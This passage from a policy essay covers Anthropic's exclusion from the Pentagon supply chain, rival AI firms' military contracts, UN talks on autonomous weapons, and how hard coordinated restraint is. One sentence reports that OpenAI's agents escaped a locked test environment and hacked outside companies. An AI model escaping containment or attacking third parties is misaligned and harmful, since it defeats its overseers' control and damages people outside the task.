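The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. One concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system. In the case over that statute, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic had a back door into its delivered models. What remained was the government's distrust of Anthropic, which rested largely on the company's criticism of the Pentagon in the press. Lin found that punishing a company for such criticism violated its right to free speech.

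In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided two to one on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic under the other statute and upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. This statute refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" how a system works, and the majority held that it requires no bad motive. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

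The two courts disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Anthropic can't interfere with a model after delivering it, but its training determines what the model will refuse. An army has good reason to want to know about those refusals in advance. However, the best-documented refusals occurred at a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

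In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government, arguing that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a sound argument for buying from another supplier, which Anthropic never contested, but a much weaker one for treating the company as a security threat. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the majority's reading would apply to any contractor prepared to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association, expects the ruling to make ordinary licence terms risky for other suppliers.

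The exclusion is still in force, but on 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the judges will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

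### What the other companies agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, by May 2026 eight companies had agreed to supply AI for classified networks for "lawful operational use". They were OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

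| Company | Term on autonomous weapons | How the company could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | No lethal autonomous warfare | By contract only |
| OpenAI | Model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Its own filters, staff with security clearance, and the right to end the contract |
| Google | Model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control | No veto over lawful decisions; must help to change its safety filters on request |
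| SpaceX (xAI) | None in the Pentagon's announcement | None in the Pentagon's announcement |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. This is plausible for enforcement, because OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, where the company can watch for forbidden uses, and a drone that has lost its radio link can't use a cloud model. But a cloud model could still draw up a target list that an officer approves in seconds.

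The wording of OpenAI's contract is weaker than Anthropic's because it forbids only what law or policy already forbids. The Decoder makes a similar criticism of the phrase "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them, and officials are rewriting it. OpenAI replies that later changes will not loosen its contract because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. The published text gives the directive's date where it requires testing, but the sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date.

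Google's terms look even looser. The Next Web reported that the company confirmed a deal for "any lawful government purpose" a day after more than 580 employees urged it to refuse. The contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and according to Tom's Hardware, its restrictions may not be very solid. A Google spokesperson said the company still believed that autonomous weapons need appropriate human oversight, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

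Google once went further than Anthropic. In 2018, after staff protests, it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But a company's managers can drop such a policy whenever they choose, as Google's did in February 2025 when the company removed that promise from its published principles.

### When does one refusal matter?

One company's refusal to sell an army its AI model restrains the army only if the company's rivals refuse too or its model is clearly better than theirs, and a lead in AI may last only months. Suppose the best model handles 90 of every 100 military planning tasks correctly, the second-best 87 and the third 60. If only the maker of the best model refuses to sell, the army can use the second-best, which handles 3 fewer tasks correctly. If the maker of the second-best refuses too, the army is left with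 the third, which handles 30 fewer than the best.

Hegseth made the same calculation at the February meeting, when he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors. Agreements over the next three months proved him right about the other vendors. The Pentagon also said it wanted to avoid depending on any single vendor, which will make the next company's refusal matter even less.

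Claude's quality gave Anthropic some leverage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. But the Pentagon did not concede on autonomous weapons. The government also has a reason to compel a company whose model it cannot replace, as Hegseth had threatened to do under the Defense Production Act.

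Anthropic's refusal may have affected what other companies asked for. OpenAI added stricter wording on domestic surveillance within days, after a public backlash that sent Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Anthropic's influence on this change is unclear, because OpenAI says it already had the same two red lines. But a supplier that loses a contract can draw attention to a term that its rivals would otherwise have accepted quietly.

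### Could the companies refuse together?

Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to resist the Pentagon's demands, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies still signed agreements with the Pentagon, though OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk and asked it to offer every developer the same terms.

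A formal pact among AI developers would be legally risky under competition law. American courts are hostile to agreements among rivals to sell only on common terms, even for a good cause. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. AI developers could argue that they wanted safer weapons, not more money, but they would be arguing against the government, which is both their customer and the enforcer of the law. They can still adopt similar policies independently or lobby together for a rule that binds them all.

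Money is probably the bigger obstacle. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Companies face a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival that joined the refusal would risk the same losses, while one that stayed out could win the business.

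The US government could end the dilemma with a law that binds all American suppliers equally. But the government is also the one buying AI for military use, and it has been demanding fewer restrictions. Company restraint is most needed when the government doesn't want it, but that is also when the government can most easily break it.

### Open models and Chinese companies

Even if all the leading American developers refused military work, armed forces could still use open-weight models. Their makers publish the numbers that a model learned in training, so anyone with enough computers can run a copy and retrain it. Nobody can withdraw a copy afterwards or see what its owner does with it. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence work, although Meta's licence forbade military use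 at the time.

Open models generally trail the best closed ones by some months, so a refusal by closed developers can still delay an army that wants the best models. It does little to stop work on small drones or radar analysis, for which older models are good enough. A ban on publishing powerful models would partly solve this problem but would also take useful tools from researchers and small companies. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic, which has criticised some uses of open models, says it has never advocated such a ban.

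Chinese developers have even less room to refuse military work. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and a company in Beijing could hardly sue the army and win, as Anthropic did in August. No leading Chinese developer has publicly said that it turned down military work. Restraint by these companies therefore depends on the Chinese government.

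American companies cite the growing use of AI by potential adversaries as a reason to supply their own side, as OpenAI did for its agreement with the American military. The argument is strong for cyber defence or logistics, where a better tool helps whoever has it, but weaker for an unreliable autonomous weapon, which endangers its owner's troops whatever China does. Companies can also refuse to supply the other side. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though those firms can turn to Chinese models.

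### Asking the government for a limit

Companies face a similar problem in the race for frontier AI. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace their progress so society could adapt.

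A week later, in "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development, though not to slow it yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signers. The signers' main reason, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, is that competition pushes every company and country "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

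In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. Altman and Musk responded favourably. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also let the government block dangerous training. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the waiting period to itself.

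*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. Trump's adviser David Sacks had already accused the company of "regulatory capture" in October 2025, meaning that it was trying to shape the rules in its own favor. The suspicion is fair. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the market and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down, and a slowdown tends to preserve the leader's position.

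One reply is that the rules would also bind Anthropic, and that rivals with strong reasons to catch up supported the September call. Karpf also accepts that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and mainly objects to letting the industry police itself. That objection supports having officials write and enforce the limits, rather than having no limits.

Companies' statements that they can't hold back alone are imperfect evidence, because saying so also gives them an excuse to carry on. Their actions suggest that a developer can pause for days or weeks, but not for long enough to let its rivals overtake it. A law would solve this problem among American companies and would need only one government's consent, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

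### What a company can do alone

Some steps keep most of their value even if every rival does nothing. If a developer reports that its model misread radar data in a test, every army that uses similar software can check for the same fault. OpenAI made a disclosure of this kind in July. Companies can also let government evaluators examine a model early. Before releasing Mythos to anyone outside the company, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access.

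A developer can also choose how it delivers a model, as OpenAI did by insisting on the cloud, or decline one project while accepting others. According to The Next Web, Google confirmed its classified deal on the same day that Bloomberg revealed it had quietly dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon programme for drone swarms. Another supplier can replace Google in the swarm programme, but a developer's knowledge of its own failures is hard to replace.

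Reporting can also embarrass the company, reveal a weakness to an enemy or irritate a customer that has just punished a critic. Governments could make reporting easier by keeping reports confidential and promising not to hold them against a supplier when awarding the next contract. They have a strong interest in doing so, because American officials can't use the incident channel between Washington and Beijing to warn China about a fault that a company has kept to itself.

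## Do rules on autonomous weapons need nearly every state?

An army can build an autonomous weapon without help from any leading AI company. The weapon needs an airframe, a camera, a processor like the one in a phone, and software that recognises a vehicle or a person. Hobby shops sell the hardware, and researchers publish the software for free. Reliability is much harder to achieve, but some users care about it less than others. A navy could not accept a drone that mistook one fishing boat in twenty for an enemy ship, but such errors would matter little to a group that wants to kill people in a crowded market.

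About 100 governments want binding rules open to everyone, because so many states and armed groups could make autonomous weapons. Sceptics doubt that such rules would restrain the few armies whose weapons could start a major war.

### Who makes and uses these weapons

Some autonomous weapons are decades old. Israel's Harpy drone, which China, India and Türkiye bought, circles an area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar. Human Rights Watch (2024) names all four countries, along with Iran, as heavy investors in military AI for weapons on land, at sea and in the air. In 2021, UN experts on Libya reported that one side in its civil war had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The experts did not show that it had killed anyone on its own.

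Reports from current wars are hard to compare because journalists use the same words for different machines. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) lists Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa as places where autonomous weapons are spreading, but seems to include drones that still have a pilot. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) refers more loosely to "AI-assisted" weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists cited in Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones that can strike independently have appeared only in select cases. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly the Lupynis, which suggests that such drones are becoming more common in at least one war.

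Armed groups have used cheap drones for years. The Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, with a person flying each one. There is much less evidence that any armed group has used drones that choose their own targets. But adding that ability mostly takes software, which is easy to copy.

### Where governments discuss the rules

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a new protocol. Even if each party had a 99% chance of letting a proposal through, independently of the others, the chance that none would block it would be only about 28%. A protocol then binds only the states that ratify it. Iran and North Korea have never joined the Convention, so they would have no say in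 a protocol and would not be bound by it.

Every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, and a majority can pass a resolution, but the resolutions are not binding. Austria has sponsored one on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. The table shows the votes in the full Assembly, based on records from Human Rights Watch, the United Nations, and Bruun and colleagues.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states against |
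|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | India, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

China abstained every time. The United States had voted for the 2024 text, and Bruun and colleagues attribute its switch partly to the change of administration. Few other states made the same switch. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states supported the next version in the Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026, up from 156 there a year earlier.

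The Assembly also passed a broader resolution on military AI in December 2025, by 167 votes to 5, and scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. Governments have thought less about other military uses of AI than about autonomous weapons. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states replied, but only 31 replied to a similar request about other uses.

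Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in 2023. Governments that attend can choose whether to endorse the closing text. About 60 states endorsed the first one, in The Hague, including the United States and China. China declined to endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma.

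The United States also wrote its own text in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to test their systems, train the operators, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Nobody checks whether they keep these promises. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. An early version also promised human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that promise before other states endorsed the text.

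### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they repeated the appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". The Convention's expert group had spent three years on a draft, and support had grown for a two-tier design that would ban weapons no army could use lawfully and restrict all others.

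The experts argued at length over definitions, because these determine which weapons a rule would cover. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to count a weapon as autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages a target, partly to exclude guided missiles. Most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and feared that adding "identifies" would exempt too many weapons. In September the group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

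In October, 50 states asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol in 25 days of talks during 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises an article in The Guardian, names France, Germany and Italy among them and notes that Britain did not sign. A review conference, at which the parties could grant such a mandate, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to the proposal after that:

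1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded every operative part. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
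4. At about two on Saturday morning, the text offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding.
5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies describe the same result. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing law covers these weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The Swiss chair called the deal a significant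 achievement, but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

It is unclear why Russia resisted a single word when it could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then refused to ratify it. Perhaps it expects a ban to put pressure even on states that reject it, as treaty advocates believe. Or it may want to influence the definitions in case a later Russian government or a customer for Russian weapons has to follow them. Delegates told Løvold that the Russians said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, which fits either explanation.

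Governments that have lost patience with the Convention could start negotiations by majority vote in the General Assembly, as happened with the treaty banning nuclear weapons, or join other willing states in talks outside the UN. Bruun and colleagues found that most states still preferred the Convention in 2025 because the main military powers belong to it. That argument is weaker now, though the new mandate gives cautious governments a reason to wait until 2028.

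### Start with a few states or with all of them?

In Founders Pledge's 2022 *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, Christian Ruhl argues for starting with a few states. Ruhl thinks the gravest danger is that autonomous weapons will make nuclear war or war between great powers more likely, through faster decisions, misplaced trust in machines, and accidents. The report therefore advises donors to focus on the states most likely to build and use the weapons, perhaps beginning with talks between two of them. Ruhl judges a binding ban "not the most tractable solution" and prefers confidence-building measures, which have worked before with weapons that armies find useful.

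So far, events in Geneva have supported Ruhl's doubts about a ban. But Ruhl was advising donors on where extra money would do the most good, and argued partly that the largest campaign groups already worked on humanitarian harm. That is a good reason for a charity to fund something else, but it carries little weight for the Austrian or Mexican government, which can organise a treaty but can't negotiate with Beijing about American naval drones.

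The key states have not been very cooperative when approached without a treaty either. The United States and China turned down the 20 principles of February 2026, even though the principles were voluntary. The two countries reached their own understanding in Shenzhen that November, but it has no published joint text. Ruhl's approach has the advantage of needing few signatures, but the ones it needs are hard to get.

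Treaty advocates accept that the great powers may stay out at first. They expect a ban to influence those powers indirectly, by making autonomous weapons shameful to use and awkward to buy. A general who wants autonomous drones would have to explain to allies why the army needs weapons that most countries have outlawed. In member states, banks would stop financing the weapons and arms makers would stop producing them. A company that sells to many countries might not want a product that half of them can't buy.

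How much this would restrict supply depends on which states join. France, Germany and Italy have large arms industries, so their support for a mandate matters more than three votes normally would. But Türkiye, China and the United States, which have supplied most of the armed drones sold abroad in recent years, did not vote for the 2025 resolution, so buyers refused by France could still turn to Türkiye.

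Advocates also argue that smaller states deserve a voice, since other countries' weapons often kill people on their territory, as in Libya. Including them also has practical benefits. Ninety-six states took part in the General Assembly's consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, including some with no delegation in Geneva. They raised police use of the weapons and their spread to armed groups, which the Convention's talks mostly leave aside because they concentrate on the laws of war. A government that helped write a rule on smuggled drone parts is more likely to enforce it at its own ports.

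### What earlier bans achieved

The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions both began in the Convention. In 1996 its members could agree only on restrictions on anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing states to write a ban outside the Convention, which they signed 14 months later. After the Convention stalled on cluster munitions in 2006, Norway did the same, and a treaty followed in 2008. Each treaty needed only a few dozen ratifications to enter into force, and none had to come from a great power.

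| Ban | Route | The three great powers | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Consensus in the Convention | All joined | No confirmed use in war |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Outside the UN | None joined | Trade nearly stopped; heavy Russian use in Ukraine; five members have left |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Outside the UN | None joined | Members destroyed their stocks; Russia and Ukraine have both used them; one member has left |

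The two treaties that the great powers rejected did influence at least one of them, the United States. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped production in 2016 and blamed falling orders and the political climate, which is fair evidence that a ban can affect suppliers in a country that never signed it. The United States also exported no anti-personnel mines for about three decades and hardly used any. The export halt began in 1992, before the mine treaty existed, so the treaty can't have caused it, although the same campaign may have.

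The influence faded when a major war began. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from its stockpile in 2023 and in 2024 agreed to send anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then withdrew from the mine treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. Ukraine could not leave the mine treaty during the war, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. It announced a suspension instead, although the treaty has no provision for one.

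All six of these countries border Russia, which never joined either treaty. A state that stays out of a ban therefore weakens it most among its neighbours, who expect to fight that state. The same pattern has appeared with autonomous weapons, where Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine all abstained on the 2024 resolution (Human Rights Watch, 2024). By 2025 only Poland among them still abstained, so these governments are not firmly opposed. But voting for a non-binding text commits them to little, and Ukraine is unlikely to give up drones that find their own targets while Russia jams Ukrainian radio links.

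Despite the withdrawals, more than 150 states remain in the mine ban, and *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) reports that governments met in Laos in autumn 2026 to discuss cluster munitions. Each state that gives up these weapons also adds to civilians' safety, even when others keep them. A farmer in Angola is safer if the Angolan army lays no mines, whatever Russia does in Ukraine. Similarly, a treaty on autonomous weapons would protect some people in the wars its members fight, even if the great powers didn't join.

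The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for a ban that includes the great powers, and states agreed to it even though the Convention requires consensus. But conditions were unusually good. The United States cancelled its main project in 1995, when a Chinese company had only just begun to market a blinding laser. No army depended on one, and permanent blindness was easy to define and horrifying. Autonomous weapons might have met some of those conditions when talks began in 2014. Since then, armies have started to fight with them, and diplomats still disagree about how to define them.

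### Would rules to protect civilians prevent a great-power war?

A Harpy drone that destroys a radar on an uninhabited headland may harm no civilians. The radar is a lawful target in war, and the drone can tell it from a hospital very reliably. But if the radar is part of a nuclear-armed state's early-warning system, that state may believe a nuclear attack has begun. A treaty that required only that weapons spare civilians would allow the Harpy and perhaps even treat it as a model.

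The main weakness of a humanitarian treaty as protection against catastrophe is that many of the encounters that could start a war between great powers would take place at sea or in the air, between military machines with few civilians nearby. The General Assembly's resolutions mention arms races, miscalculation and escalation (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), but they contain no measures aimed at these dangers. An agreement on incidents between two navies would address them more directly.

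Some limits would serve both purposes. Under the two-tier design, states could restrict how long an autonomous weapon may operate, over what area, and against which kinds of target, and require that a person be able to stop it. Suppose a drone on patrol meets foreign ships at random, on average once every 48 hours. A 24-hour patrol has about a 39% chance of at least one meeting, and a two-hour patrol about 4%. A short time limit set to protect fishermen would therefore also give the drone fewer chances to fire on a frigate, unless the navy flew twelve times as many patrols in response.

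These limits would lower the risk of a great-power war only if the great powers accepted them. The United States and Russia oppose binding rules, so a treaty could not cover any pair of rivals that includes either of them. India and Pakistan are one of the few dangerous pairs left. Pakistan has long called for a treaty, but India voted against the 2023 resolution. At the Geneva conference, 98 states supported binding rules or were open to them, by Stop Killer Robots' count in Jurist, but their support would have almost no effect on a clash in the South China Sea.

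The talks in Geneva may still help the great powers in a smaller way. Most states in the expert group came to accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", meaning that how much control a weapon needs depends on where and how an army uses it. India and Israel had reservations, and the United States regards such control as useful guidance, not a legal duty. But over years of argument, delegates have learned what the phrase has to cover, from a weapon's design to its use. American and Chinese officials have yet to say what being "involved" in a military decision means, and they could start from that work without joining any treaty.

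### Do narrower bans need fewer states?

A ban is easier to accept if it covers fewer weapons. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons designed to attack people or whose effects nobody can predict, and only restricting the rest. Armies could keep the systems they value most, such as those that shoot down missiles or hunt for tanks. A ban on small anti-personnel drones would be narrower still.

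States would give up more by restricting autonomous weapons than they did with lasers. In Ukraine, small drones are used to attack individual soldiers every day, and autonomy helps the drones keep going when jamming cuts off the pilot. The closest precedent is again the anti-personnel mine, in a sense a very crude autonomous weapon, since its victim sets it off and nobody decides at that moment whether to kill. Most states gave up these mines, but the great powers and, more recently, Russia's neighbours decided they could not.

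China's position shows how a ban can be too narrow to serve its purpose. Since 2018, China has said it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But in a 2022 paper it called weapons "unacceptable" only if they are lethal, run without any human intervention, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and teach themselves new behaviour beyond what people expect. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so every great power could join a ban on it without changing any of its weapons programmes.

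A narrower ban may require fewer concessions but still need as many members. Stopping every attack by small anti-personnel drones would require police and customs officers in nearly every country to look for them, and they would still miss some workshops. An attack that killed as many people as a nuclear bomb would need far more drones than one workshop could make quickly. At 50 drones a week, a workshop would take 38 years to make 100,000. Making that many within a year would take factories, or dozens of workshops that a government had chosen to tolerate, along with a steady supply of motors, batteries and cameras.

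Much of that supply comes from China, whose companies make most of the world's consumer drones. The smallest coalition that could prevent massacres by drone swarms would therefore be China and the other states with large drone industries, including Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye, Iran and the United States. China has required export licences for some drones and parts since 2023, but both sides in Ukraine still fly drones full of Chinese components. The licences have made these parts more expensive and slower to obtain, which hinders a terrorist group more than an army with its own purchasing agents. To stop an army, China would have to refuse to sell to either side, and Russia is one of its closest partners.

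## How do the measures compare once coordination is counted?

Each of the seven families of measures depends on different actors and reduces a different danger. For example, China could do more than any other state to keep drone parts from terrorists, but only the United States can repair its own nuclear warning software. The table shows the smallest group of actors whose cooperation would be enough for each family.

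| Measures | Smallest sufficient coalition | Effect of a holdout | Verification needed | Danger reduced | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic rules | One state, for the risk from its own forces | Small, unless the holdout is the most careless state | None by foreigners | Mistaken launch; accidents with autonomous weapons | American law and directive in force, directive under revision |
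| Confidence-building measures | Two rivals, such as the United States and China | Fatal if it is one of the two; otherwise small, except for allies in the same waters | Little, since each side sees how the other behaves | Incidents that escalate into war | US–China incident channel agreed, with no public rules for its use |
| Commitments on nuclear command | Each pair of rivals | Endangers its rivals, but others' precautions still help | Desirable for states that fear a first strike, but not yet possible | Mistaken or automated launch | The United States, China, Britain and France have promised human control |
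| Chip restrictions | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan; for rented chips, data-centre hosts too | Large if it can expand production | Checks on buyers and data centres | Race for frontier AI | In force, and extended to rented chips in November |
| Verified limits on frontier AI | The United States and China at first; later chip-supplying states and data-centre hosts | Fatal if it is one of the two; otherwise grows with time | Chip tracking and inspection of data centres | Race for frontier AI, including loss of control | Researchers' drafts only |
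| Company policies | Every developer whose model an army would accept | Cancels a refusal if its model is nearly as good | Contracts, or monitoring through the cloud | Unreliable autonomous weapons; unreported faults | Eight companies supply classified networks; Anthropic excluded |
| Treaties on autonomous weapons | The rivals themselves, for great-power war; China and other large drone makers, for swarms | Large among neighbours who expect to fight it | Hardly possible for software, easier for visible limits | Massacres by swarms; some incidents | Experts have until 2028 to draft an instrument that may not bind anyone |

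Two countries may be too few even for a short limit on frontier AI. Scher and colleagues favor a small number of parties so that the agreement can respond quickly, and the United States and China could probably maintain a limit by themselves for a year or two. But reliable checks built into chips may take two to five years to develop, so the limit could end before the tools for a longer one are ready. This is a reason to include the chip-supplying states from the start.

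Chip restrictions reduce danger only if a wider American lead makes the race safer. People can reasonably dispute whether these restrictions have any benefit, whereas for the other measures they mostly dispute how large the benefit is.

The entry on companies covers refusals to sell, which a single rival can undo by making the sale. Getting faults reported, however, takes only one developer. The entry on treaties considers only their effect on catastrophic risk. A ban that saved a few thousand civilians a year in its members' own wars would be a considerable achievement, and it wouldn't require the United States or Russia to join, but it would barely change the chance of an event that kills a million people.

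### How to weigh ease against effect

One rough method is to multiply three estimates: the chance that the coalition forms, the chance that it complies, and the share of the total risk that the measure removes if it does. Take a narrow measure, such as rules for encounters between two navies, and a broad one, such as a verified limit on frontier AI. With invented numbers, the sums are:

- Narrow: 0.6 × 0.8 × 5% = 2.4%
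- Broad: 0.05 × 0.7 × 50% = 1.75%

The narrow measure comes out ahead, but the broad one would overtake it if its chance of forming exceeded 2.4% ÷ (0.7 × 50%), or about 7%. This ranking is uncertain because diplomats can't tell a 5% chance from a 7% chance.

The share of risk removed is just as uncertain. If naval and air incidents make up a tenth of the total risk and the rules halve the danger from them, the rules remove 5% of the total. If such incidents make up a fifth, the same rules remove 10%.

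Public forecasts of whether an agreement will form can vary widely. In *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events, 19 forecasters gave a 35% chance that the United States and China would sign such a treaty before 2030. In Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, 22 forecasters gave 16% on a nearly identical question. Both forecasts predate the talks of 2026. Either would put the broad measure far ahead if it applied to the same agreement, but Metaculus would also count a treaty that only monitored AI development, which would not halve the risk.

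The three estimates also affect one another. Negotiators can nearly always raise the chance of agreement by weakening the terms, but this reduces the agreement's effect. In Geneva in November 2026, negotiators got every state to consent to a text on autonomous weapons by removing almost all the provisions that would have restrained them.

Ranges are more honest than single figures, and they show what is worth finding out. The ranges below are also invented.

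| | Chance it forms | Chance it complies | Risk removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow measure | 40–80% | 60–90% | 2–10% | 0.5–7.2% |
| Broad measure | 1–15% | 40–90% | 20–70% | 0.1–9.5% |

The results overlap too much to rank the two measures. For the broad measure, the highest estimate of its chance of forming is 15 times the lowest, a much wider spread than for its other two estimates. A government considering a limit on frontier AI would therefore learn most by finding out what Beijing and Washington might accept. For the narrow measure, estimates vary most on how much risk it would remove, so more crisis exercises would help more than asking governments again what they would accept.

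A government deciding where to send its diplomats needs to know how much their work would change each measure's chance of forming. Suppose a year of effort raises the narrow measure's chance from 60% to 65%, or the broad one's from 5% to 6%. The first gain is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 5%, or 0.2 percentage points of total risk. The second is worth 0.01 × 0.7 × 50%, or 0.35 points. The extra year can therefore be better spent on the broad measure, even though its total is lower.

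The method also assumes that a broken agreement does no harm. If one side complies with a limit on frontier AI while the other cheats, the side that complies may end up in more danger than before. If a broken agreement raises the total risk by 10%, the broad measure's value falls from 1.75% to 0.05 × (0.7 × 50% − 0.3 × 10%), or 1.6%. The loss is small here only because the agreement is so unlikely to form.

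### What have experts been asked?

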